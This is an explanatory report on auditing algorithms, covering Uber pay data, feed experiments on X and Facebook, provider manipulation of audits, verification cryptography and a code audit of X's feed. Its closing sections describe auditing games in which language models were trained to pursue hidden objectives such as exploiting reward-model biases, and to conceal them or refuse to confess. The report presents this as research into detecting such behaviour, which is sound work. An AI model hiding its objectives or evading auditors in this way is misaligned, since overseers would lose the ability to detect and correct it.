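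The researchers spent two years working with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit organisation for gig workers. Drivers authorised it to request their data on their behalf, and 258 volunteered the results, which covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Each response contained 40 to 45 disorganised files, which the researchers wrote software to join. They removed names and disguised driver numbers before the main analysis.

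Drivers' accounts shaped what the audit measured. At a workshop with 15 drivers, one described a passenger who had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32, and the audit later calculated Uber's share of each fare. Others complained about unpaid waiting, so the audit measured waiting time. It also calculated hourly pay in two ways, one counting only the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger, as Uber does, and the other including time spent waiting for a job, which a UK employment tribunal had ruled is also work. Drivers called the tribunal's version "the real line" on the chart.

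| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, not counting it | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's mean share of a fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median share of a fare | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept per driver for each hour on a trip | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after, adjusted for inflation but not for drivers' costs such as fuel. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers.

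Uber had said its average share was stable, and the mean supports this. But Uber now takes a larger share of the fare on expensive trips. For example, if it keeps 15% of a £10 fare and 35% of a £40 fare, its mean share is 25%, but it keeps £15.50 of the £50 total, or 31%. The audit could detect this only because it had records of individual trips. Since December 2024, Uber has shown drivers a weekly average, which would hide this pattern.

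The audit's evidence that pay became less predictable is weaker. The researchers trained models on one year's trips and tested them on later years, using R², a score that is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, while one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023. But a model trained on 2019 trips, well before dynamic pricing, scored 0.83 on 2024. Unstable models, as well as Uber's prices, may therefore have contributed to the low 2023 score.

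Even a company's own records needed interpretation. They had no number linking a payment to a trip, so the researchers matched the two by time. For a year from February 2022, the fare field stopped showing what the passenger had paid, which left a gap just before the change the audit was studying. Comparing hourly pay before and after the change also cannot prove that dynamic pricing caused the fall, because passenger demand and the number of drivers may have changed too.

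Such audits may become harder in the EU. The European Commission has proposed letting companies charge for or reject requests from people who abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data", according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. Under that wording, a company could charge or refuse a driver who wants to check their pay. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warns that the change would weaken a central tool for uncovering discrimination. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports a similar warning from the European Trade Union Institute. The member states agreed a position on the wider package in October 2026, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026).

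### Surveys

Surveys can measure things that logs don't record, such as whether a feed makes people angry or they understand why an app rejected them. They cost less than the other methods and can include people who use only phones. The auditor draws a sample, explains what will happen to the answers, and asks about specific recent events where possible. A random sample of the population is better than a panel of volunteers but costs more.

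However, people do not reliably remember what a system showed them. In an advertising study, 244 participants recognised only 41% of the ads that had appeared on their screens, and claimed to recognise 21% of ads that had not. Asking sooner can help. Piccardi and colleagues placed short surveys inside the X feed to ask people how they felt about the other political party at that moment. Participants answered with a slider that had no starting position and showed no number, to avoid suggesting an answer.

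### Auditing the system and its users together

The advertising study was a sociotechnical audit, an approach its researchers introduced in 2023. Such an audit combines an algorithm audit with a user audit, in which the auditor varies what people see and records how they respond. The researchers built a browser extension and web application called Intervenr to run both audits.

In the first week, Intervenr recorded the ads that each participant received. In the second, it replaced each participant's ads with ads that had been targeted at another participant, chosen at random. The replacements were also real ads, so they differed mainly in not being targeted at the person who saw them. Participants rated their interest in the ads on a scale from 1 to 7 after each week. They could also inspect the recordings and delete anything they wanted. Each participant earned $30 for completing the study,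 but only 244 of the 402 who set up the extension finished.

Participants rated their interest in their own ads at 3.9 on average, just below the neutral score of 4, and in their partner's ads at 2.7. Targeting therefore made ads more appealing. After a week of seeing their partner's ads, participants rated them about 17% higher than before. The researchers suggest that some of the benefit of targeting comes from repetition. This conclusion is tentative because everyone switched in the same week. Without a group that kept its own ads, they cannot separate the effect of the swap from other changes between the two surveys.

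### Two experiments on X

Piccardi and colleagues avoided that problem by randomly assigning people to an altered or unaltered feed, without X's permission. Their extension intercepted the feed as it loaded and sent it to the researchers' server, where they used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. One experiment, with 727 participants, tested moving these posts far down the feed, and a second, with another 529, tested adding more of them. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds kept X's order. The study ran for ten days in summer 2024, with no changes to the feeds in the first three. *Science* published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

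Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer of the hostile posts raised the rating by 2.1 points (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1), and seeing more lowered it by 2.5 (0.2 to 4.8). The researchers equate these shifts with about three years of change in American public feeling. Both intervals come close to zero, but the two experiments and the surveys inside the feed support each other. The surveys inside the feed also showed changes in anger and sadness, but the survey taken afterwards did not.

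Random assignment lets the experiment show that the reordering changed these participants' feelings in the short term. The control groups also used X's own algorithm, so the experiment cannot show how much that algorithm contributes to hostility. An auditor would need to compare it with an alternative to measure that.

Gauthier and colleagues made such a comparison in 2023, also without X's cooperation. They paid US users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks, chosen at random, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved some opinions to the right:

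| Opinion | Effect of switching the algorithm on, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | 0.7 to 8.7 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | 0.8 to 10.2 |
| Has a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | −7.4 | −13.0 to −1.8 |

The algorithm had no detectable effect on party allegiance or on hostility between the parties. Switching it off did not shift opinions back either. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because people who tried the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, and would have kept seeing their posts in the chronological feed. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off could therefore miss an effect the algorithm has already had.

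Like Morosini and colleagues' comparison of X's two feeds, this design cannot separate the effect of ranking from the effect of the posts that the algorithm adds. The difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and off is also less certain than the effect of switching it on, because people were randomly assigned a feed for the study but had chosen their earlier feed themselves. The difference remained after the researchers reweighted the two groups to match on characteristics such as age and education, but they acknowledge that the groups might still differ in unmeasured ways, such as in their desire for control.

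### When volunteers differ from other users

Self-selection can mislead an auditor who wants to describe all users. Suppose an auditor uses donated data to estimate what share of the videos on an app are about dieting. Half the app's users are under 30, but three-quarters of the donors are. Within each age group, people who worry about dieting videos see more of them and are also more likely to donate.

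| Age group | Share of all users | Share of donors | Dieting videos seen by all users | Dieting videos seen by donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 50% | 75% | 14% | 16% |
| 30 and over | 50% | 25% | 4% | 6% |

The true average is 9%, but the donors' average is 0.75 × 16 + 0.25 × 6 = 13.5%. The auditor can correct for age by giving each younger donor a weight of two-thirds (50/75) and each older donor a weight of 2 (50/25). The estimate then falls to 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 6 = 11%. This removes 2.5 points of the 4.5-point error, and the other two remain because donors differ from non-donors of the same age. Weighting also reduces precision. With these weights, 300 donors provide about as much information as 225 unweighted ones.

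More donors would not necessarily help. The error in the unweighted average is

error = (1 − r) × (donors' average − non-donors' average)

where r is the share of users who donate. If r is 13%, the non-donors' average in this example is about 8.3%, and the error is 0.87 × 5.2, or about 4.5 points. The number of donors does not appear in the formula. Inviting ten times as many people at the same donation rate would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong answer.

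An auditor can weight donated data only by characteristics known for both the donors and the population, and these may not be the ones that matter. *How Representative Are Data Donations?* (Bruns, 2026) describes a project that invited about 4,600 people from a random sample of the Dutch population to donate; 500 did. Because the project had already surveyed the whole sample, it could compare donors with the rest of the sample. Donors were older and better educated, had more digital skills, trusted science more and were less left-leaning. Population statistics could supply weights for age and education, but rarely for trust in science.

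Weighting cannot make up for people who are missing from a sample altogether, such as phone-only users in a study that relies on a desktop extension. The Uber audit had a similar problem, because its 258 drivers, out of about 100,000 in the UK, had signed up with a group that campaigns for gig workers. They resembled other drivers in age and sex but may have had more trouble with Uber than most, and weighting by age would not correct for that.

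Self-selection distorts some other kinds of result less. In the Dutch project, correlations between people's characteristics and their online behaviour were often similar among donors and in the full sample, though some changed direction. In an experiment, self-selection affects both groups in the same way, so the comparison between them remains fair, even if the effect would differ in other people.

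Unequal drop-out can bias even that comparison. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, 22.7% of people who had to change feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who did not. The difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance, but the researchers also calculated how much the results could change if the people who left had differed from those who stayed. They concluded that drop-out did not explain the effects.

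## Working with data and interfaces the provider supplies

A provider has records of all its users, including those who would never donate data or install a browser extension. If it shares them, an auditor can study events too rare to show up in a panel of volunteers, and can see what people were shown and what they did next. Some providers offer an API that returns posts, ads or predictions on request. Others release a prepared dataset, or run a joint study in which their own staff handle the data. In each case the auditor depends on evidence that the audited company selected and prepared.

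Joint studies can also change the product itself, including phone apps, where a desktop browser extension cannot remove ads. For *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a team of academics and Meta staff removed political ads from the feeds of 25,925 consenting Instagram users for six weeks before the 2020 US election, and did the same on Facebook. They found no detectable effect on turnout, polarisation or political knowledge. NORC's *2020 Election Research Project* supplied surveys for the same collaboration and, with participants' consent, collected their platform logs, web browsing and public records of voting and campaign donations.

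### Facebook's dataset for academics

Social Science One, which arranges academic access to company data, worked with Facebook on a dataset about shared links. King and Persily announced that it held more than ten trillion numbers about 38 million web addresses, each shared publicly more than 100 times between January 2017 and July 2019. Researchers could see what kinds of people had viewed, shared and liked each link.

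In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found that the dataset Facebook had given researchers did not match figures on top posts that the company had published that August. ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* reports that Facebook blamed a technical error. The company had included only about half of its US users, those who engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021). Researchers had been publishing from the data for two years.

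Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) were able to measure the error's effect by repeating their analysis on corrected data, in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*. For December 2018, the share of clicks that went to fake news was 10% in the flawed data and 7% in the corrected data, so the error had made Facebook look worse than it was.

But in a representative sample from the measurement company Nielsen, the proportion was only 2.5%. Most of the remaining gap came from the 100-share threshold, which Facebook had disclosed from the start. People who see a fake news link are more likely to share it publicly, so more of those links pass the threshold. The threshold distorted the result more than the hidden error did, and the researchers needed an outside sample to find out by how much.

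A provider's choice of measure can mislead even if its data are correct. Facebook's Widely Viewed Content Report ranked websites by how many people had seen a link to them. The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) applied that measure to a panel of users whose feeds The Markup had recorded, and got a similar top 20. When it counted appearances instead of people, many sensationalist sites appeared more often than mainstream news. A site that 1,000 people see once each has more viewers than one that 500 people see 20 times each, but only a tenth of the appearances.

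### The Meta 2020 election studies

Meta let outside academics design experiments on its platforms during the 2020 US election. The first four papers appeared in July 2023. For one of them, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave a random group of Facebook users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and left a control group on the usual algorithm. The algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one.

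The usual algorithm had changed during the experiment. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed around the election, partly to make unreliable news less visible. The 2023 paper did not report these changes. Bagchi and colleagues used the dataset of shared links, which Meta had also supplied, to estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

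By a rough calculation, the algorithm's advantage would shrink from 41% to 22% without the emergency changes, if those changes had cut untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24% throughout. If such content made up 10% of the chronological feed, it made up 5.9% of the algorithmic one, and would have made up about 7.8% without the changes. The true correction could be larger or smaller because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, their study periods do not match exactly, and a surge of election rumours may have hidden part of the drop.

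Nobody outside Meta and a congressional committee can work out the correction properly, because the full list of changes is not public. *We Know a Little About Meta's “Break Glass” Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes a leaked committee memo that covers 12 of the 63 changes. Meta switched several of these off around the start of December 2020, so the control group's feed probably changed again before the experiment ended.

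The researchers stood by their results and noted their earlier warning that a different ranking system might give different ones. Meta said it had been open with them about its actions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The editor of *Science*, which had published the study, said the paper needed no correction but ran an editorial so that readers would know of the concerns. That seems right, because the experiment fairly compared two feeds as they were in those months but is weak evidence about Facebook's algorithm at other times. An auditor who joins such a study should have the provider agree in writing to log and date every relevant change to the system.

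In Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), the company wrote that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence". The project had its own observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, who sat in on more than 500 hours of meetings. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but called its independence "independence by permission" and advised against using the project as a model. Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, interviewed him about the reasons:

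- Meta paid for the study. The academics took no money from the company, but without becoming temporary employees they could not see raw data on individual users. They checked code, and watched over a shared screen as Meta's staff ran analyses.
- Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and did not let the academics invent new changes to the feed.
- Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta said no. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that network data would have been possible.
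- Meta's researchers suggested finishing the feed experiments first, and had told Wagner that these were the least likely to show large effects. They were also the easiest to analyse, so he could not tell whether the company was protecting its image.

Meta did not repeat the partnership for the 2024 election, and in August 2024 it closed an important research tool. US Senator Markey wrote to the company to object, but he had no power to compel it to act.

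### How a provider could deceive an auditor

Neither Facebook case proves an intent to deceive, but a later case looks deliberate. Japanese regulators were using Meta's public Ad Library to look for scam advertisements. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the keywords and celebrity names they searched for, run the same searches itself, and deleted the ads that came up. As a result, the regulators saw a cleaner platform than users did. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) uses the episode to introduce audit manipulation, in which a provider gives auditors answers or data that differ from what the deployed system produces.

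The vendor of the CV-screening tool could manipulate an audit as follows:

1. The auditor sends 400 CVs, half from women, and will fail the tool if the pass rates for men and women differ by more than five percentage points.
2. The vendor recognises the queries, because the auditor announced the audit or uses a special account.
3. The tool passes 80 of the 200 men (40%) and 60 of the 200 women (30%).
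4. Before replying, the vendor changes ten of the women's rejections to passes. The women's rate rises to 35%, and the tool passes the audit.
5. Real applicants continue to get the tool's original decisions.

Godinot and colleagues show that the number of answers the provider must change is at least

m = (d − ε) × n

where d is the true gap, ε is the gap the auditor tolerates, and n is the size of the smaller group in the test. Here that is (0.10 − 0.05) × 200 = 10. If only 40 of the 400 CVs had come from women, two changes would have been enough, so an unbalanced test is easier to cheat.

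The auditor cannot detect this from the pass rates, because a tool that really passes 35% of women would produce the same rates. Sending more CVs through the same channel only measures the wrong rate more precisely.

A provider can also answer honestly during the audit and replace the model afterwards, a threat that *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) analyses. In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculated how much unfairness a provider could add without changing its answers for the audited people. In the worst case, the gap between the groups can grow by at least (N − B)/s, where N is the number of people whose decisions the provider could reverse to widen the gap, B is the number of people audited, and s is the size of the larger group.

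For example, suppose a model passes 40% of 1,000 men and 40% of 1,000 women. The company could widen the gap in men's favour by passing the 600 rejected men and rejecting the 400 women who had passed, so N is 1,000. After an audit of 400 people, it could still widen the gap by (1,000 − 400)/1,000, or 60 percentage points. This assumes the model can give any pattern of answers. The logistic regression and neural network models that Verma and colleagues tested allowed less manipulation than the theoretical worst case. Larger audits reduced the manipulation but did not eliminate it.

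Some manipulation also changes what users see. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) models a platform that knows how an auditor scores harmful posts and promotes lower-scoring versions of the same content. Comparing the auditor's data with users' feeds would not reveal this, because the two would match. The auditor needs a measure that gives a hateful message the same score regardless of wording.

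### Detecting manipulation

An auditor who already knows something about the right answers is more likely to detect manipulation by the provider. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the auditor collect a private set of labelled examples and count how often the provider's answers disagree with the labels, since too many disagreements suggest manipulation.

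For the CV tool, recruiters could label the 400 CVs as qualified or unqualified. Suppose an honest vendor's tool might differ from these labels on up to 20% of CVs, and this tool's original answers differ on 15%, or 60 CVs. Even if all ten changed answers contradict the labels, the rate rises only to 17.5%, so the check would miss the manipulation. The labels also have to stay secret, because a vendor that knew them could reverse the rejections of women whom the recruiters had labelled qualified, making its answers look both fairer and more accurate.

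Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the idea on models that predicted employment from US census data and on models that recognised features in photographs of celebrities. Providers could often hide 10 to 20 percentage points of the gap between groups, and sometimes all of it. As the researchers increased the number of queries from 100 to 5,000, the gap a provider could hide in one test, detecting whether a celebrity was smiling, shrank towards zero. Unmanipulated models are so accurate at this task that a few extra errors stand out. In the other three tests, providers could still hide some unfairness even at 5,000 queries. The researchers' theory also shows that private labels are useless against the best manipulation if the labels show no gap between the groups.

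An auditor can instead compare the provider's answers with an independent source, allowing for normal differences between the two. For the CV tool, the auditor could resubmit some of the test CVs through an ordinary customer's account. For a platform, the auditor could use scraped pages or donated records, provided they cover the same items, dates and places as the provider's data.

Records with known answers can also be planted among the audit queries. If the provider alters m of n answers and the auditor has planted k records, Godinot and colleagues give the chance of catching at least one alteration as

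1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

where q is the chance that the provider cannot tell a planted record from the rest. The table shows the result for 400 queries if it never can (q = 1).

| Answers altered | 20 planted records | 100 planted records |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 39% |
| 10 | 40% | 92% |
| 50 | 93% | More than 99% |

If the provider can spot half of the planted records, the 92% falls to 72%. The formula also assumes that the system always gives the same answer to the same input. If it does not, the auditor needs more than one changed answer before making an accusation.

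Repeating queries some weeks after the audit can reveal that the provider has since switched models. The repeats should come from a different account, because a provider that recognises the auditor can return the answers it stored during the audit.

The auditor should also ask for raw logs, not summaries, that record the time, model version and decision for each case. A provider could falsify the logs too, but the false entries would have to match records that other people hold, such as an employer's list of applicants. Giglietto found the Facebook error by comparing two sets of figures in this way. EU law allows vetted researchers to request platform data.

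Godinot and colleagues propose a way to keep the provider from knowing which answers the auditor will check. The vendor would label 4,000 CVs and send the auditor a digest that commits it to those labels. The auditor would then fetch 400 of them by private information retrieval, which encrypts the request so that the vendor cannot see which records its server returns. By the formula above, the vendor would have to alter at least 100 labels instead of ten to bring the gap across all 4,000 within the limit, which gives the auditor more false labels that it might catch. The method needs no change to the model and little extra computing. It doesn't prove which model produced the labels, so the auditor still needs planted records or another source.

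Several auditors can pool their results to cover more cases, but a provider could recruit one of them to submit false figures. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes checking each auditor's reports against that auditor's own past reports, because comparing auditors with each other would penalise an honest one who tests unusual cases.

### Technical ways to verify the evidence

All of these checks look for signs of cheating from outside. Goyal and colleagues found that seeing more of a model's internals can also help, but a provider might fake those too. Several technical methods let a provider show that evidence is genuine, or let an auditor analyse data the provider will not release.

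| Method | What it provides | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Remote analysis | Results of the auditor's own analysis, without a copy of the data or model | That the provider ran the analysis faithfully on the real system |
| Secure computation | A joint result, while each side's inputs stay hidden from the other | That the inputs were genuine |
| Protected hardware | Evidence that a given test ran on a given model and dataset | That the hardware is secure, and that users get the same model |
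| Proof of inference | Proof that a model with fixed weights gave a particular answer | That the model is fair, and that answers without a proof came from it |
| Proof of training | Proof that a stated training process produced the weights | That the training data were suitable |

Remote analysis proves little by itself, but it can be powerful. An interface can support every white-box technique that Casper and colleagues list without ever releasing the weights. Secure computation suits audits in which the auditor also has data to keep private, such as test CVs from real people. The two sides exchange encrypted or masked values and learn only the final fairness score.

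Protected hardware adds evidence of what ran during an audit. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses trusted execution environments, isolated areas of a processor that encrypt their memory and can sign a statement of the code they ran. The provider loads its model and the auditor loads the test, and neither sees the other's material. The hardware runs the test and signs the result, which goes into a public registry where users can check whether they are using the audited model. A prototype ran standard safety tests on Meta's Llama 3.1. Godinot and colleagues object that everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and that regulators cannot always dictate where a model runs.

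Cryptographic proofs avoid that dependence. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that those weights produce this output from this input. If the proof is zero-knowledge, anyone can check it without learning the weights. In *NanoZK* (2026), the provider proves each layer of a language model separately, which lets many machines share the work. The checker compares the commitment with the model's announced identity.

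The main obstacle has been the time needed to produce a proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, which took 388 seconds to prove one run of the language model Llama-2-7B and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. The paper's own method commits to all the intermediate values of a run in about six milliseconds and then opens only those along a path through the network. Checking takes 12 milliseconds. But the proof is about 3.4 MB, compared with 183 kB for zkLLM, and it reveals the weights on the path, which a provider may refuse to disclose.

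*FlashProve-Next* (November 2026) is designed for commercial language model services. It checks a sample of the calculations behind each response without revealing the weights. The provider must commit to the weights before learning what the checker will ask. In models that use only some of their components for each word, the provider never has to read the unused ones.

Proving how a provider trained a model takes much more work. One system, ZKAudit, needed 328 seconds to prove a single training step of an image model with 3.5 million weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) takes less time to certify the outcome of training a much larger language model than earlier systems took to prove one training step of a small model. Its benchmarks used model dimensions from public configurations but synthetic input values, so they measure speed and do not certify a real training run.

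If only the auditor's answers come with proofs, the provider can still use another model for the public. Users therefore also need proofs tied to the same commitment. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 protocol by Franzese and colleagues that goes further by certifying a model's fairness on the data it receives in use. Even then, a proof about the CV tool's model would not cover the software that extracts text from CVs or the pass mark the employer chose, unless the vendor and employer included them.

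A provider can also choose a misleading model without falsifying anything. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) describes a developer that trains many models, picks the one that suits its purposes, and does not mention the rest. The chosen model came from the stated code and data, so even retraining it would reveal nothing wrong. The paper proposes that developers register in advance how they will train and select models, so that auditors with the code and data can check whether the disclosed model came from that plan.

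## Examining code, models and training data

An auditor who can examine a system's internals can measure its results and also look for their causes. The code contains the system's rules, and configuration settings determine how strongly each rule affects the result. A model's weights encode its learned behaviour, and its training data may reveal the source of a fault.

Suppose the CV-screening tool rejects many women who took time off to raise children. Its code might subtract points for gaps in employment. An auditor can find that rule by reading the code, but also needs the setting for the size of the penalty to know the rule's effect. The rule does nothing if the penalty is set to zero, but at half a point per month, a CV with a 12-month gap loses six points, which would lower a score of 64 to 58, below the pass mark of 60.

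If the code contains no such rule, the model may have learned to penalize employment gaps. Probably no single weight represents them, so the auditor has to run the model and study what happens inside it. If the training data then shows that recruiters used to reject people with gaps, the data is a likely source of the fault. To confirm this, the vendor could retrain the model without those records and see whether the penalty disappears.

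### A code audit of X's feed

Auditors have rarely been able to read a recommender system's code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) cite a review of 176 algorithm-auditing studies, only one of which, a study of news apps, inspected source code. In November 2026 they published an audit of the code behind X's For You feed. X had voluntarily released much of this code in 2023. In September 2025 it published a major update that added calls to Grok, the company's language model.

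The release has about 615,000 lines, too many to read from start to finish. Bekavac and Mayer instead walked backwards from the finished feed:

1. They listed the components that X's own publications described as live or recently changed.
2. They opened the code that assembles the feed and followed its connections to each of those components.
3. They set aside any component that the current feed never calls. This is the reachability check.
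4. They traced each remaining component's inputs upstream until the trail ended, either inside the release or at something X had not published.
5. They classified each component by how much of it an outsider can inspect, and recorded every missing item as a dead-end.

They used X's public statements only to decide where to look, and checked every claim about the code against the code itself. Their classification has four levels:

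- Class I components are fully inspectable, because the release includes both the logic and its values. One example is a rule that drops posts more than 48 hours old.
- In Class II, the logic is visible but X sets the values elsewhere. The code multiplies the score of a post by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow its author, but X can override that number.
- In Class III, an auditor can see the code call an outside service, but not how the service works. The component that fetches Grok's labels for each post is one of these.
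- Class IV components are only names. The code refers to a table of "evergreen" posts, for example, without any sign of how a post gets into it.

To show how the classes combine, Bekavac and Mayer followed one reply through the system, from a user with X's paid blue checkmark to a viewer who does not follow that user.

| Stage | What the code does | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Finding posts | Merges about 35 sources of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow | II for the choice of sources, III for outside indexes |
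| First filters | Drops the reply if it is too old, a duplicate or already seen | I |
| Adding information | Fetches the author's checkmark status, a similarity score and, if switched on, Grok's labels | III |
| Ranking | Calls a model that predicts 15 kinds of engagement, then combines the predictions into a score | III for the model, II for the weights |
| Later filters | If switched on, removes posts that Grok labels as gore, adult content, spam or violent | II for the filters, III for the labels |
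| Assembling the feed | Inserts advertisements and other items at fixed positions | I, except for a video carousel in Class IV |

The ranking stage shows how little a visible formula may reveal. With the code's default settings, the reply's score is

score = 0.75 × 0.75 × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …)

where each p is the predicted probability of one kind of engagement, such as a like, and each w is its weight. The first 0.75 applies because the viewer does not follow the author, and the second because the post is a reply. But all 30 ranking weights in the public code are 0.0, so the formula as published would give every post a score of zero. X supplies the real weights when the system runs.

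Changing those weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while another has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If a reply counts twice as much as a like, the first post ranks higher, with a score of 0.12 to the second's 0.10. If a reply counts 27 times as much, a ratio that appeared in documentation for the 2023 release, the second ranks higher, with 0.85 to the first's 0.37.

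Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead-ends in code that the feed still uses. They include the ranking models, the definitions of Grok's labels and the switches that determine which components run. As a result, an outsider cannot tell how much a paid checkmark helps a post, what causes a post to be labeled "spam", or which kinds of engagement X rewards.

The reachability check also prevented inactive code from being mistaken for active code. The release still contains old code that refers to 36 parameters the 2025 version no longer defines. One of them let posts by verified authors reach non-followers without the usual like or follow from someone in the viewer's network. An auditor who skipped the check might have reported this as a current advantage for paying users. The 2023 code also multiplied the scores of users with the blue checkmark by four for followers and by two for everyone else. Those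 boosts no longer run, but the ranking model still receives the author's checkmark status, and the effect of this can't be determined from the code.

Code can also give limited support to a provider's claim. Grok can label a post as politically left, right or neutral, but according to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, ranking factor or model input in the release that uses the label, but the code can log how many posts with each label a given viewer receives. Logging is off by default, and the release does not show whether X has turned it on or what else might read the logs.

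Auditors would need more than extra code to close the gaps. Bekavac and Mayer ask for the values that X uses in production, a list of the pipelines that run, and new releases whenever the live system changes. For Grok, they want the prompts, the label definitions and the accuracy of each label. Auditors would also need a sample of the stored labels, because a language model may label the same post differently the second time. To measure how much the checkmark affects a post's score, an auditor could ask X to score matched posts with the checkmark status switched on and off. Vetted researchers could request such material under the EU's Digital Services Act, whose rules on researcher access neither mention nor exclude source code.

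The audit describes the code as it stood in September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse the rewritten version that X published in a separate repository in January 2026. An outsider also cannot confirm that the code a company publishes is the code it runs.

### Looking inside a language model

Reading code helps even less with a language model, because nearly all of the model's behaviour comes from its weights. Auditors have developed several ways to study the weights indirectly.

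The simplest is a linear probe. A layer's activations are a list of numbers, and the probe multiplies each one by a separate weight and adds up the results. To build a probe that detects tests, a researcher can run prompts such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user", average the activations for each kind, and subtract the real-user average from the evaluator average. The differences serve as the probe's weights. If a new prompt produces a high total, the model may be treating it as a test. The probe may also have picked up something incidental, such as the word "evaluator".

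Other interpretability tools try to make activations readable. A sparse autoencoder breaks them down into features with short descriptions, such as "AI regulation". A logit lens converts a middle layer's activations into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. An activation oracle is a second language model trained to answer questions about the first one's activations. With steering, the auditor adds a direction to the activations while the model is answering, to test whether that direction causes a change in behaviour or is only correlated with it.

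A fine-tuning test trains the model further. If a model fails an exam but does well after training on one or two correct answers, it probably already had the ability. If the developer shares the training data, the auditor can use semantic search, which finds documents by meaning, to look for material that might have taught the model a suspicious behavior.

### The hidden-objective game

An auditor who finds nothing wrong cannot tell whether the model is sound or the methods are weak. To test their methods, researchers train a fault into a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it, an exercise called an auditing game. In a 2025 game, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit the known biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports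 that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

Depending on their access, the teams could use behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data. The team that failed had no such samples and, as Goyal and colleagues note, could only query the model through an API. Because that team lacked both the data and the weights, the game cannot show which of the two it needed. Only one team was in this position, so skill or luck may also have played a part.

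AI agents can start the same game afresh each time, whereas people cannot replay it once they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. It often fixated on an early idea, but when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were key to winning. However, the researchers had developed the agent on the same game, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

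### Later tests of auditing tools

Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing tools on many more models. They started with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents describing it. They also used two methods of training the models not to confess, which produced 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. An attempt counted as a success if any of the ten was right, which raises the success rates.

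| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools do not use the model's internals, but they need an interface with more options than a chat app. Without the helper model, they did no better than ordinary chat, because the agent used them too little or used them badly.

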